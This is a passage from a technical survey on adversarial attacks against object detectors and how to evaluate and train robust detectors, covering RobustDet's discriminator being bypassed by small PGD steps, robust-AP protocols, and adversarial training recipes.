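None of these tests includes adversarial attacks. Chen, Xie and colleagues say that Det-AdvProp largely outperforms Zhang and Wang's adversarial training in both clean accuracy and robustness. The appendix they cite as evidence compares the two methods for D1 and D3 on clean COCO and COCO-C. It has no results under adversarial attack, so "robustness" there means resistance to natural corruption. For D3, the difference on COCO-C is 0.9 points.

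### From photographs to drawings, and to fog

Training on weakly attacked images can help much more when the test images look very different from the training images. In *Adversarially Trained Object Detector for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Fujii, Kera and Kawamoto (2021) trained YOLOv3 on PASCAL VOC photographs and tested it on clip art, watercolours and comics. They used plain adversarial training with one FGSM step at a budget of 1, without separate statistics for clean and attacked images. They also trained on Cityscapes street photographs and tested on the same kind of scenes with simulated fog. The scores are AP50, averaged over three training runs.

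| Training images | Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | Clip art | 37.6 | 45.3 | 44.2 |
| PASCAL VOC | Watercolours | 49.2 | 55.3 | 42.1 |
| PASCAL VOC | Comics | 26.7 | 29.5 | 59.0 |
| Cityscapes | Cityscapes with fog | 27.2 | 9.5 | 9.6 |

Fujii and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of feature that networks use. Some are fine patterns that predict the class well but that a small perturbation can destroy. Others, such as shape, are closer to what people see and survive small perturbations. Adversarial training makes the detector rely on the second kind. This helps with a drawing of a dog, which has few of the fine patterns found in photographs. But a foggy street still has many of them, so the detector loses useful information by ignoring them.

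To predict which case applies, they computed the Fréchet distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in a detector's features. This distance separates fog from the three kinds of art, but it doesn't predict the size of the gain, because comics are the furthest from photographs and improved the least.

The fog result also contrasts with Det-AdvProp, which improved detection under all 15 corruptions in COCO-C, including fog. Det-AdvProp may have avoided such a loss because it kept clean images in training, with their own statistics. The cause is uncertain, though, because the experiments also used different detectors and datasets, and Cityscapes has only 2,975 training images, far fewer than COCO.

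### RobustDet

Det-AdvProp always uses the clean statistics at inference, whereas Dong and colleagues' detector, RobustDet, chooses between clean and attacked processing for each image. RobustDet extends SSD with a discriminator, convolution layers that have several sets of filters, and a module that reconstructs the clean image.

The discriminator is a small network that looks at the image first and outputs $M$ weights, $\pi_1$ to $\pi_M$, that sum to 1. Each modified convolution layer stores $M$ versions of its filters, or kernels, and mixes them with these weights:

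$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \pi_i \, \theta_i.$$

Suppose there are two versions of a filter, and a certain weight is 0.4 in the first and −0.2 in the second. If the discriminator outputs (0.9, 0.1) for a clean image, the layer uses the weighted sum, 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × (−0.2) = 0.34. If it outputs (0.2, 0.8) for an attacked image, the layer uses −0.08, so the two images effectively pass through different networks.

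Dong and colleagues realised that an attacker could also fool the discriminator, and that the wrong filters would be disastrous for the detector. They therefore trained it with a triplet loss, which compares three images at a time. One is a reference image $x^a$, another is an image $x^p$ of the same kind (clean or attacked), and the last is an image $x^n$ of the opposite kind:

$$L_{\text{aid}} = \sum \max\left(0,\; \text{JS}(D(x^a), D(x^p)) - \text{JS}(D(x^a), D(x^n)) + 0.6\right).$$

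$D$ is the discriminator, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The loss reaches zero only when the discriminator's outputs for a clean and an attacked image differ by at least 0.6 more than its outputs for two images of the same kind. With natural logarithms, the divergence can't exceed 0.69, so the loss pushes the discriminator to give nearly identical outputs for images of the same kind and almost completely different outputs for clean and attacked images.

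The reconstruction module works on features from the middle of the network. From these features, the detector predicts a mean and a spread for each value and draws a random sample, from which a decoder rebuilds the image. The loss is the squared difference between the rebuilt image and the clean image, even when the input was attacked. This pushes the features of an attacked image towards those of its clean original. At inference, the detector uses the predicted means and doesn't need the decoder.

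Dong and colleagues tested RobustDet on PASCAL VOC with an attack budget of 8. Li, Chen and Hu, who call RobustDet AARD, later attacked the released model with the same budget and number of steps but a smaller step size. The table gives AP50, and CWA stands for the class-wise attack.

| Detector | Tested by | Clean | A_cls | A_reg | CWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SSD | Dong and colleagues | 77.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
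| RobustDet without reconstruction | Dong and colleagues | 75.4 | 41.5 | 45.2 | 42.4 |
| RobustDet with reconstruction | Dong and colleagues | 74.8 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 48.0 |
| Ordinary SSD | Li, Chen and Hu | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| RobustDet | Li, Chen and Hu | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

Under A_cls, the score fell from 41.5 to 0.7. RobustDet did slightly worse than an SSD with no defense. Its clean accuracy was real, but the detector is not robust.

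Dong and colleagues also reported good results on COCO, with 36.7 on clean images and 20.6 under A_cls. Versions built on Faster R-CNN and YOLOX, another single-stage detector, scored 26.5 and 32.3 under A_cls on PASCAL VOC. Li, Chen and Hu did not re-test these detectors, but all depend on the same discriminator, so there is little reason to trust the scores without a stronger test.

### How small steps bypass the discriminator

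According to Li, Chen and Hu, earlier papers tested their detectors with PGD steps as large as the whole budget of 8. If such an attack starts from the clean image, its first step changes nearly every pixel value by 8. Later steps can only move a value between −8, 0 and +8 relative to the original. The discriminator therefore always receives large changes, which it has learned to recognise, and selects the filters trained on attacked images.

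Li, Chen and Hu used steps of 2. They found that the discriminator works only on large perturbations, and that several small updates easily get past it. After the first small step, the discriminator still classifies the image as clean, so the detector uses its filters for clean images. These filters are probably about as fragile as those of an ordinary SSD, which fails almost completely at a budget of 2. The attack can therefore succeed before its changes are large enough for the discriminator to detect.

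The detection loss depends on the discriminator's output, so its gradient also runs through the discriminator. If changing a pixel would bring in the robust filters and lower the loss, the gradient points away from that change. An attack with small steps can therefore keep the image in the range that the discriminator classifies as clean, even as the changes approach 8, while a step of 8 is likely to overshoot that range.

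Dong and colleagues report an AP50 of 52.0 under DAG, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. DAG normally moves each pixel value by at most 0.5 per step, so it should also get past the discriminator. Implementations of DAG for SSD may differ, and Li, Chen and Hu didn't repeat this test.

The tests of RobustDet's individual parts also used the weak attack, PGD with large steps. Removing the triplet loss lowered the score under A_cls from 41.5 to 37.3. Removing the reconstruction loss from the version with the reconstruction module lowered its score from 45.9 to 27.5. These drops show that both losses helped against that attack, but not whether either makes a detector robust.

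Nor did RobustDet's success on the original conflict measurements guarantee robustness. Training it on one kind of image changed the loss on the other by less than 0.1 on average, and the two gradients were almost at right angles. The mixing formula alone can produce this. The gradient for each stored filter $\theta_i$ is the gradient for the mixed filter multiplied by $\pi_i$. If the discriminator outputs (0.9, 0.1) for clean images and (0.1, 0.9) for attacked ones, the entanglement $R$ is multiplied by

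$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1^2 + 0.9^2} = 0.22.$$

With a perfect switch, entanglement would be zero. Low entanglement therefore confirms that the discriminator can separate clean images from the attacked images it was trained on. But an attacker only needs to find an attacked image that the discriminator classifies as clean.

### Newer methods and adaptive attacks

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still repeats the original claim that RobustDet scores higher than MTD and CWAT on both clean and attacked images, although it reports RobustDet scoring at least 20 points lower on attacked images than on clean ones. The re-test supports only the claim about clean images.

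*LipSSD* avoids extra modules, on the grounds that they complicate the detector and may depend on particular attacks. Instead, it limits how far the class scores can move when the image changes. If no score can change by more than $K$ times the length $\lVert \delta \rVert_2$ of the perturbation, a lead of $m$ between the top two classes can't disappear unless

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \ge \frac{m}{2K}.$$

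Larger leads therefore make a detector more robust. LipSSD controls them with a temperature $\tau$, which multiplies the class scores inside the classification loss. When $\tau$ is high, even a small lead gives a low loss, so training favours accuracy. Lowering $\tau$ forces training to produce larger leads, which reduces accuracy somewhat. The developer can choose the balance between accuracy and robustness by adjusting only $\tau$, although the two still conflict.

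The tests of LipSSD were more demanding than the original tests of RobustDet. They included attacks with full knowledge of the detector: 40 steps of PGD on each loss, 100 steps of DAG, and 50 steps each of three attacks that make the detector miss objects, detect nonexistent ones or mislabel them. LipSSD has no discriminator to fool, so an attack on its ordinary loss tests the whole defense.

Two other recent methods deal mainly with patches. *KDAT* (Levi, Grolman and colleagues, 2025) combines adversarial training with knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce the outputs or features of another. It reports that Faster R-CNN and DETR improved by 2 to 4 points on clean images and by 10 to 15 on attacked ones. If these gains hold up under adaptive attacks, robustness to patches need not reduce accuracy on clean images. However, RobustDet's results also looked good on both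 kinds of image at first, and they did not hold up when the step size was changed.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, avoid the conflict by training only on clean images. For each video frame, their system uses random noise to generate small changes to a detector's weights, runs several of the resulting detectors and combines their detections. They considered an adaptive attacker who knows the entire system except the random noise drawn at run time. The defense is slow when it runs all the time, with ten generated detectors processing 5.4 frames per second on a small onboard computer, compared with 66.9 for a single ordinary one. Wu and colleagues therefore also offer a mode that switches the defense on only when a tracked object suddenly disappears.

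## Testing whether the reported robustness is real

RobustDet lost nearly all its robustness when other researchers changed one setting of the attack. A robust AP is a score under a particular attack, and a stronger attack may lower it. The score means little unless the paper uses a strong attack and states the attack's settings.

### A procedure for measuring robust AP

The steps below mostly follow the protocol that Li, Chen and Hu used to re-test earlier methods. They assumed, as is usual, that the attacker has full knowledge of the detector.

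1. Choose the test images. For PASCAL VOC, use all 4,952 images of the 2007 test set. For COCO, use the 5,000 validation images of the 2017 edition. Tune the defense on other images.
2. Measure clean AP. Report AP50 on both datasets, and on COCO also COCO AP and the scores for small, medium and large objects.
3. Set the budget. Li, Chen and Hu use 8 on PASCAL VOC and 4 on COCO. Add a few smaller and larger budgets to see how the score falls.
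4. Run PGD for 20 steps with a step size of ε/4. Also try ε/10, ε/2 and ε, and keep the size that lowers AP most.
5. Start once from the clean image and several times from random points within the budget.
6. Attack each loss separately with A_cls and A_reg, then both together with the class-wise attack (CWA). If the detector has an objectness loss, attack that too.
7. Compute the gradient through the whole detector, including any module that the defense adds.
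8. Run the same code on an undefended detector of the same type. Its AP should fall close to zero.
9. Report AP under every attack, and use the lowest value as the robust AP.

Li, Chen and Hu tried the four step sizes in step 4 and found ε/4 the strongest, but a different step size may be strongest against another detector. The step size also has to suit the number of steps. With a budget of 8, twenty steps of ε/10 can move a pixel value by 16, just enough to cross from one edge of the budget to the other. Ten such steps from the clean image would barely reach the edge.

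AutoAttack, the standard tool for testing the robustness of classifiers, combines several attacks that need no tuning. Li, Chen and Hu did not use it because it is slow on detectors and some of its attacks only make sense for classification.

Even their simpler protocol takes a lot of compute. One 20-step attack on the PASCAL VOC test set needs about 99,000 forward and backward passes, roughly the same number as six epochs of ordinary training. Testing four step sizes for each of three losses takes the equivalent of about 72 epochs. Choosing the step size on a few hundred images and running only the strongest version of the attack on the full set would take less compute.

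### Why AP has no simple worst case

Combining several attacks is easy when evaluating a classifier. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack, and the share of such images is the worst-case accuracy. This works because accuracy is an average over images, so the choice of attack for one image doesn't affect the results for the others.

AP, however, ranks the boxes from all images in a single list. Suppose a test set has two images, A and B, with one dog in each. In image B, the detector finds the dog with a score of 0.95 but also reports three false dogs with scores of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.4. One possible attack on image A adds a false dog with a score of 0.9 and leaves the real dog at 0.6. Another adds nothing but lowers the real dog's score to 0.3.

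| Attack on image A | AP on image A alone | AP on both images |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a false dog | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Lowers the real dog's score | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The second attack seems harmless on image A alone, but it does more damage than the first over both images, because the three false boxes in image B now rank above the real dog in image A. If image B had no false boxes, the first attack would do more damage, giving an AP of 0.83 compared with 1.00 for the second. The most damaging attack on one image therefore depends on the boxes in all the others.

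Finding the true worst case would require trying every combination of one attack per image. With three attacks and 4,952 images, there are $3^{4952}$ combinations, a number with more than 2,300 digits. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) describes the same problem for segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel, where the usual score also depends on all test images at once.

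The lowest AP over complete runs is therefore only an upper limit on the worst-case AP. Mixing attacks may lower it further, for example by keeping the attack with the highest loss for each image and computing AP on the mixed set. Results from segmentation suggest this is worth the effort. *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) reports that several attacks together sometimes give a much lower limit than any one of them. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) used a strong set of attacks and found far less robustness in leading models than earlier tests had, and in many cases none.

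Simple error counts avoid the problem. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), which attacks detectors for radar images, reports the share of objects missed and the number of false boxes per image alongside AP. At a fixed confidence threshold, the number of missed objects is a sum over images and the number of real objects stays the same, so keeping the attack that hides the most objects in each image gives the exact worst case among the attacks tried. The same method works for false boxes, although the attack that creates the most false boxes in an image may not be the one that hides the most objects.

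These counts depend on the threshold, so testers have to set it in advance. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.5 for detectors with a fixed list of classes and 0.3 for detectors that can look for any named object.

### What smaller steps can reach

At a budget of 8, an attack that starts from the clean image and takes steps of 8 can change a pixel value only by −8, 0 or 8. With steps of 2, the change can also be −6, −4, −2, 2, 4 or 6.

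Now suppose the loss peaks at a change of +5 and falls on both sides. The two attacks then move the value as follows.

| Step size | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The large steps keep jumping over the peak, while the small ones stay within 1 of it. A random start helps the large steps only a little, because from a starting change of 3 they can reach only −8, −5, 0, 3 and 8.

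Taking more steps doesn't solve this problem. Dong and colleagues tested RobustDet with FGSM and with PGD of 5, 10 and 20 steps, and took its strong scores as evidence that it could withstand attacks unlike those in its training. But if the steps were as large as the budget, as Li, Chen and Hu report, all these attacks searched the same coarse grid.

### The re-test on PASCAL VOC

Li, Chen and Hu posted their re-test in 2023 and revised it in February 2025. They attacked every detector for 20 steps, with a step size of 2 and a perturbation budget of 8. They trained the MTD, CWAT and plain adversarial training detectors themselves, starting from detectors already trained on clean PASCAL VOC images. All scores are AP50.

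| Detector | Training | Clean | A_cls | A_reg | CWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | Ordinary | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| SSD | Plain adversarial | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 20.3 |
| SSD | MTD | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 | 19.6 |
| SSD | CWAT | 54.2 | 21.0 | 38.5 | 20.4 |
| SSD | RobustDet | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | Plain adversarial | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 | 21.8 |
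| Faster R-CNN | MTD | 60.0 | 18.2 | 39.7 | 20.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | CWAT | 58.2 | 19.1 | 39.8 | 20.8 |

Adversarial training did improve robustness, raising the score under A_cls from about 1 or less to about 20 on both detectors. However, training with the specially designed attacks no longer beat plain adversarial training. For each detector, the three methods scored within 1.4 points of each other under every attack, and none was consistently best.

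In Zhang and Wang's experiments, MTD beat training on the summed losses by 10.8 points under A_cls, but here it is 1.1 points behind on SSD. One reason may be that Zhang and Wang's baseline was weak. Their SSD trained on the summed losses had a clean AP50 of only 38.7, compared with 54.8 for the corresponding detector of Li, Chen and Hu. CWAT's lead over the unclipped sum also shrank, from 5.1 points in Chen and colleagues' tests to 0.3 points here.

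Li, Chen and Hu conclude that all three earlier papers overestimated robustness. That is clearly true of RobustDet, where only the step size changed. The evidence against the other two is weaker because the re-test used newly trained detectors. CWAT's score under A_cls fell only slightly, from 22.4 in the original paper to 21.0. MTD's fell from 29.1 to 19.6, but its score under A_reg rose from 31.9 to 38.1, which a stronger attack can't explain. CWAT's lead on COCO has not yet been tested with the smaller step size.

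*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, from August 2026, still ranks RobustDet above MTD and CWAT, using the scores in RobustDet's own paper and without mentioning the re-test. It also reports a new experiment that adds RobustDet's mixed filters to a Faster R-CNN for BDD100K, a dataset of driving scenes. The filters lowered clean AP from 30.2 to 19.8. Under 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 16, the modified detector scored 6.2 and the ordinary one 0.18. The attack may have been weak, which makes this modest gain in robustness uncertain. At a budget of 4, it left the ordinary Faster R-CNN at 18.7, whereas Li, Chen and Hu lowered an ordinary Faster R-CNN on COCO from 40.5 to 0.0 at the same budget with half as many steps. The different datasets and losses may account for some of this gap. The 2026 paper gives the attack's budget and number of steps but not its step size.

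### Three different results for DAG

The same attack can produce very different results in different papers. Three papers used DAG, which gives proposals wrong labels, to attack an undefended SSD with a VGG-16 backbone on the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set. The detector's AP50 under attack was 0.3 in one paper, 4.9 in another and 29.1 in the third.

| | Zhang and Wang | Chen and colleagues | Dong and colleagues |
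|---|---|---|---|
| Clean AP50 | 72.1 | 75.2 | 77.5 |
| AP50 under DAG | 0.3 | 29.1 | 4.9 |
| Batch normalisation in the backbone | yes | yes | no |
| Number of DAG steps | not stated | not stated | 150 |
| Budget for DAG | 8 | not stated | not stated |

DAG relies on proposals, which SSD doesn't have, so each team had to adapt it. Zhang and Wang used the sign of the gradient at each step instead of scaling the gradient as the original does. Chen and colleagues wrote their own version for single-stage detectors and say only that its results resemble those in the paper on UEA, an attack that generates perturbations with a trained network. Dong and colleagues chose 150 steps to make the attack effective. Too many settings are missing to tell which difference matters most.

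Chen and colleagues' version of DAG is clearly too weak to measure robustness. It lowered the AP50 of an undefended SSD with a ResNet-50 backbone only from 80.6 to 79.5, while ten steps of A_cls lowered the same detector's AP50 to 7.0. Zhang and Wang's version of DAG lowered the AP50 of their own ResNet-50 SSD to 0.4.

These differences became misleading when Dong and colleagues put scores from all three papers into one table. The DAG column lists 28.5 for MTD, taken from Zhang and Wang, and 50.3 for CWAT, taken from Chen and colleagues, so CWAT seems to beat MTD by almost 22 points. In Chen and colleagues' own table, where both detectors faced the same version of DAG, the difference is 1.7 points. CWAT also appears to gain 45.4 points over an undefended SSD in the combined table, but the gain is 21.2 points when measured against Chen and colleagues' own undefended SSD.

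The MTD row in this table seems to combine two detectors. Its score of 18.2 under CWA matches the version of MTD that Chen and colleagues trained, while its other scores match Zhang and Wang's. To compare defenses fairly, one has to run the same implementation of each attack on all of them.

### Signs of false robustness

Several patterns in the results suggest that an attack has failed, not that the defense has worked.

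| Sign | Check |
|---|---|
| An undefended detector keeps much of its AP | Strengthen the attack until that detector falls close to zero |
| AP changes sharply with the step size | Try sizes from ε/10 to ε and report the lowest AP |
| AP is still falling at the last step | Add steps until it levels off |
| AP stays high at very large budgets | Raise the budget until AP approaches zero; if it never does, look for a fault in the attack |
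| Images made to fool another detector do more damage than a direct attack | Look for a part of the defense that blocks or distorts the gradient |
| The defense adds a module that judges the input or output | Add a term to the attack that also fools this module |
| The defense uses random numbers at run time | Average the gradient over several random draws at each step |
| The test uses only the attacks from training | Add attacks with other aims, such as hiding objects or swapping labels |

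The first check is to test how strong the attack is on an undefended model. Li, Chen and Hu did this for a benchmark for panoptic segmentation, which labels every pixel and also separates individual objects. The benchmark's own attack had lowered an undefended model's score to 12.3. Theirs lowered the score of the same type of model to 1.5, so they concluded that the benchmark had probably overestimated the robustness of its defended models.

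As expected, the ordinary Faster R-CNN's AP on BDD100K fell as the attack budget grew, from 30.2 on clean images to 28.4, 25.4, 18.7, 4.2 and 0.18 at budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Images made to fool RetinaNet, a single-stage detector with the same backbone, lowered the Faster R-CNN's AP to 0.34, which was less damage than the direct attack did.

The defense in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* is an example of an added module. It runs an object detector and a segmentation model on the same image and raises an alarm if they disagree about the objects. An attack on the detector alone lowered their agreement from 0.91 to 0.10, which makes it easy to notice. The paper also tested an adaptive attack that maximises

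$$\beta L_{\text{con}} + (1-\beta)(L_{\text{det}} + L_{\text{seg}}),$$

where $L_{\text{det}}$ and $L_{\text{seg}}$ are the losses of the two models and $L_{\text{con}}$ measures how similar their outputs are. This attack kept the agreement at 0.52 while lowering the detector's AP from 29.8 to 1.2.

The alarm still separated clean from attacked images well, scoring 0.95 with $\beta$ at 0.995, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This test is much more informative than one with ordinary PGD alone, although a different way of measuring agreement might produce a stronger attack.

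Attacks on transformer-based detectors can also target the attention maps, which determine how strongly each part of the image influences the others. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) makes these maps collapse, which causes detection to fail. Such an attack could be a useful additional test when a detector was trained only against attacks on the detection loss.

Testing with other attacks can also change which method looks best, as with the two MTD-trained detectors in *LipSSD*.

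### Protocols in newer benchmarks

DetecBench, from *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), is the broadest recent benchmark of whole-image attacks and covers 61 detectors. It runs two attacks on each detector: PGD, with a random start, and BIM, the same attack started from the clean image. Both take 20 steps of size 2.55 at a budget of 8. For each detector, the benchmark computes COCO AP over the whole dataset under each attack and keeps the lower value. The attacks seemed to level off after about ten steps.

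DetecBench's procedure is close to the one above, but it doesn't attack the classification and box-regression losses separately. DetecBench acknowledges that generic attacks may miss weaknesses specific to detection. It mainly tests published detectors with ordinary training, and leaves support for adversarial training methods to future work. Its results are therefore more useful for comparing detector designs than for choosing between methods such as MTD and CWAT.

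A budget of 8 can be too large to show which models are more robust. In the paper's segmentation tests, nearly every model failed completely at that budget. This is another reason to report several budgets.

*Corrupting Attention* compares attacks more strictly. It lists each attack's budget and number of steps beside the resulting COCO AP on the 5,000 COCO validation images. It also separates attacks computed on the tested detector from those computed on a substitute. The three papers that used DAG would have been much easier to compare if they had done the same.

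Adversarial patches need their own evaluation protocol. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 defenses against 13 attacks on 11 detectors. They found that the AP of the attacked object is a better measure of a defense than how accurately the defense finds the patch. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* sets the IoU threshold at 0.5 and keeps each patch at the size the attacker optimised it for.

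### Guarantees from median smoothing

All these tests only give upper limits on robustness, since a better attack may always exist. A certified defense provides a lower limit, because it proves that no attack within a certain budget can change the output by more than a known amount. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first such defense for object detectors that works with any model and needs no retraining. It treats detection as predicting numbers, such as box coordinates, and takes the median of the predictions for many noisy copies of the image. The median works better than the mean because a few extreme predictions can shift the mean a long way.

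The guarantee covers perturbations up to a given length, $\lVert \delta \rVert_2$. If the noise is Gaussian and this length equals its standard deviation, the median prediction stays between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the predictions for noisy copies of the clean image. But changing all 270,000 values of an SSD input by 8 gives a length of about 4,157. The same guarantee at that length would require noise with a standard deviation about 16 times the full range of a pixel value, which would make the image unrecognizable. Li, Chen and Hu note that certified methods for detectors still work only against very small perturbations.

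## Choosing the starting weights and training schedule

In the re-test on PASCAL VOC, training with specialised attacks such as MTD and CWAT gave almost no improvement over plain adversarial training. These detectors all started from weights trained only on clean images. Li, Chen and Hu then used a backbone already adversarially trained as an ImageNet classifier and adjusted the training to suit it. Faster R-CNN's AP50 under the A_cls attack rose from 19.0 to 32.2, and its clean AP50 rose from 58.5 to 69.7.

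One argument for starting from weights adversarially trained on ImageNet is the amount of data. Adversarial training needs many more images than ordinary training, and PASCAL VOC has only 16,551 training images, while ImageNet has about 1.3 million. A detector that starts from ordinary weights has to learn all its robustness from the smaller set.

### The recipe

For Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, the procedure is as follows:

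1. Take a backbone that has already gone through adversarial training on ImageNet. Li, Chen and Hu used a ResNet-50 that Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) released with *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*
2. Add the usual detection layers without changing the detector's structure.
3. Use AdamW, an optimiser that scales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient. Set the learning rate to 0.0001 for the head and to a tenth of that for the backbone.
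4. Train with "free" adversarial training, described below, at a budget of 8. Attack the ordinary total loss and use each batch four times in a row.
5. Train for the equivalent of 24 epochs, and divide the learning rates by ten after the 16th and again after the 20th.

MTD or CWAT can replace the plain attack in step 4, but neither helped on Faster R-CNN, where the plain attack and CWAT both scored 32.2 under A_cls and MTD scored 30.8. On SSD, the recipe raised the plain attack's score from 20.7 to 25.2 and CWAT's from 21.0 to 27.7, so CWAT may still help a little there. Li, Chen and Hu think Faster R-CNN gained more than SSD because its input images are larger.

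On COCO, the recipe raised AP50 by 7 to 10 points over adversarial training from ordinary backbones for each of three very different detectors. These gains were measured under the class-wise attack at a budget of 4.

### Free adversarial training

PGD training uses the backward pass of each attack step only to find the gradient for the pixels, although the same pass could also provide the gradient for the weights. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, proposed using both. Their algorithm starts with a perturbation $\delta$ of zero and repeats the following steps $m$ times for each batch:

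1. Add $\delta$ to the images and compute the loss.
2. Run one backward pass to get the gradient for the weights and the gradient $g$ for the pixels.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss.
4. Update the perturbation to raise the loss, using a step as large as the whole budget: $\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}(\delta + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(g), -\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$.

Each batch starts with the perturbation left over from the previous one. The algorithm uses every batch $m$ times per pass through the dataset, so it divides the number of epochs by $m$ to keep the number of weight updates the same as in ordinary training. With $m = 4$, a 24-epoch schedule becomes six passes through the dataset.

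This saves computation but makes the attack somewhat worse. Step 4 uses a gradient from before the weight update, so the perturbation is always slightly out of date. The first update on each batch also uses a perturbation made for different images. These first updates are half of all updates when $m = 2$ and a quarter when $m = 4$. A larger $m$ reduces this share, but the detector then trains on the same images many times in a row and makes fewer passes through the dataset.

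Each attack step is as large as the budget, so the perturbation stays on the coarse grid that made earlier robustness tests unreliable. The grid did much less harm in training, since the trained detectors stayed robust when Li, Chen and Hu attacked them with steps of 2.

Their pseudo-code averages the pixel gradient over the batch, as does the printed algorithm for CWAT. The version to implement is the original algorithm by Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, which computes a separate gradient for each image.

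On CIFAR-10, free training with $m = 8$ took 785 minutes and gave a classifier 46.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Training against seven-step PGD took 5,418 minutes and gave 45.8%, while ordinary training took 780 minutes. Free training is "free" only in the sense that it takes about as long as an ordinary run with the same number of updates. *Fast is better than free* (2020) points out that ordinary training can finish in minutes on CIFAR-10 and hours on ImageNet, while free training takes over ten hours on CIFAR-10 and two days on ImageNet.

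Li, Chen and Hu compared three values of $m$ with full PGD training, which used ten steps of size 2. All four detectors were Faster R-CNNs with the robust backbone, and the scores are AP50 on PASCAL VOC.

| Training attack | Clean | A_cls | A_reg | CWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, m = 2 | 75.7 | 25.7 | 45.9 | 26.7 |
| Free, m = 4 | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 | 34.4 |
| Free, m = 6 | 64.7 | 31.1 | 49.7 | 33.8 |
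| Ten-step PGD | 68.9 | 32.4 | 51.3 | 34.6 |

Free training that used each batch four times ($m = 4$) scored within one point of PGD training on every measure. Using each batch twice instead of four times gave a clean AP50 6 points higher but a score under A_cls 6.5 points lower. Using each batch six times gave worse results than four on all four measures.

The paper gives the training time for PGD as "20×", relative to the 12-epoch schedule that detection researchers call "1×". The recipe's 24 epochs are "2×", so PGD training took about ten times as long. This agrees with the number of backward passes per update, which is eleven for ten-step PGD and one for free training.

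Another way to save compute is to make each training image with a single FGSM step, which takes roughly twice the compute of ordinary training. But *SORA* (2026) notes that this can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which a model learns to resist the one-step attack but remains vulnerable to attacks with several steps.

### What the backbone and learning rate contribute

The next table separates the effect of the starting weights from that of the optimiser and learning rate. All the detectors are Faster R-CNNs that Li, Chen and Hu adversarially trained for 24 epochs. Those with an ordinary backbone had first been trained for detection on clean PASCAL VOC images.

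| Backbone | Optimiser | Backbone learning rate | Clean | A_cls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | SGD | full | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| Ordinary | AdamW | full | 54.2 | 20.0 |
| Robust | SGD | full | 64.7 | 29.0 |
| Robust | AdamW | full | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Robust | AdamW | one fifth | 63.4 | 28.5 |
| Robust | AdamW | one tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| Robust | AdamW | one hundredth | 67.5 | 30.8 |
| Robust | AdamW | zero (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |

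The earlier methods used the older optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD). With SGD at the full learning rate, replacing the ordinary backbone with the robust one gained 6.2 points on clean images and 10.0 under A_cls, which is most of the improvement under attack. Detectors that started from ordinary ImageNet weights, without clean detection training first, did worse than any in the table, scoring 15.7 or 18.3 under A_cls depending on the optimiser.

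With AdamW at the full learning rate, the robust backbone added only 1.2 points under A_cls and nothing on clean images. Freezing the backbone worked far better, which suggests that the full rate destroyed features that were already useful. A tenth of the full rate worked even better, because the backbone could adapt to detection without losing those features. The exact value isn't critical, because all the rates tested between a hundredth and a tenth of the full rate gave between 30.8 and 32.2 under A_cls.

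Adversarial training can destroy robustness, probably again because the dataset is small. At a high learning rate, the backbone replaces features learned from over a million ImageNet images with features fitted to fewer than 17,000 photographs, which work on the training images but generalize less well. The head also starts out random, so its early gradients are a poor guide to which backbone features are worth keeping.

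AdamW probably makes this worse because it divides each gradient by its recent size, so even a weight with a tiny gradient moves by up to about the learning rate at each step. Under SGD, such a weight would hardly change, because each update is proportional to the gradient. With AdamW at a learning rate of 0.0001, a hundred steps in the same direction move a weight by about 0.01, which is a large change in a network where most weights are no bigger than a few hundredths. A tenth of that rate reduces the change to about 0.001. Li, Chen and Hu didn't test this explanation, but it fits the much smaller damage under SGD.

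### Longer training and better pre-training

The recipe's success might be due to longer training overall, since extra computation went into its backbone. To check this, Li, Chen and Hu trained detectors with ordinary backbones for up to 120 epochs (a "10×" schedule), five times the recipe's 24. Robustness rose slightly, then levelled off far below the recipe's.

Training longer with the robust backbone didn't help much either. Doubling the schedule to 48 epochs raised clean AP50 from 69.7 to 70.1 but lowered the scores under A_cls, A_reg and the class-wise attack by about a point each. The paper describes this as a modest gain, but only the clean score improved.

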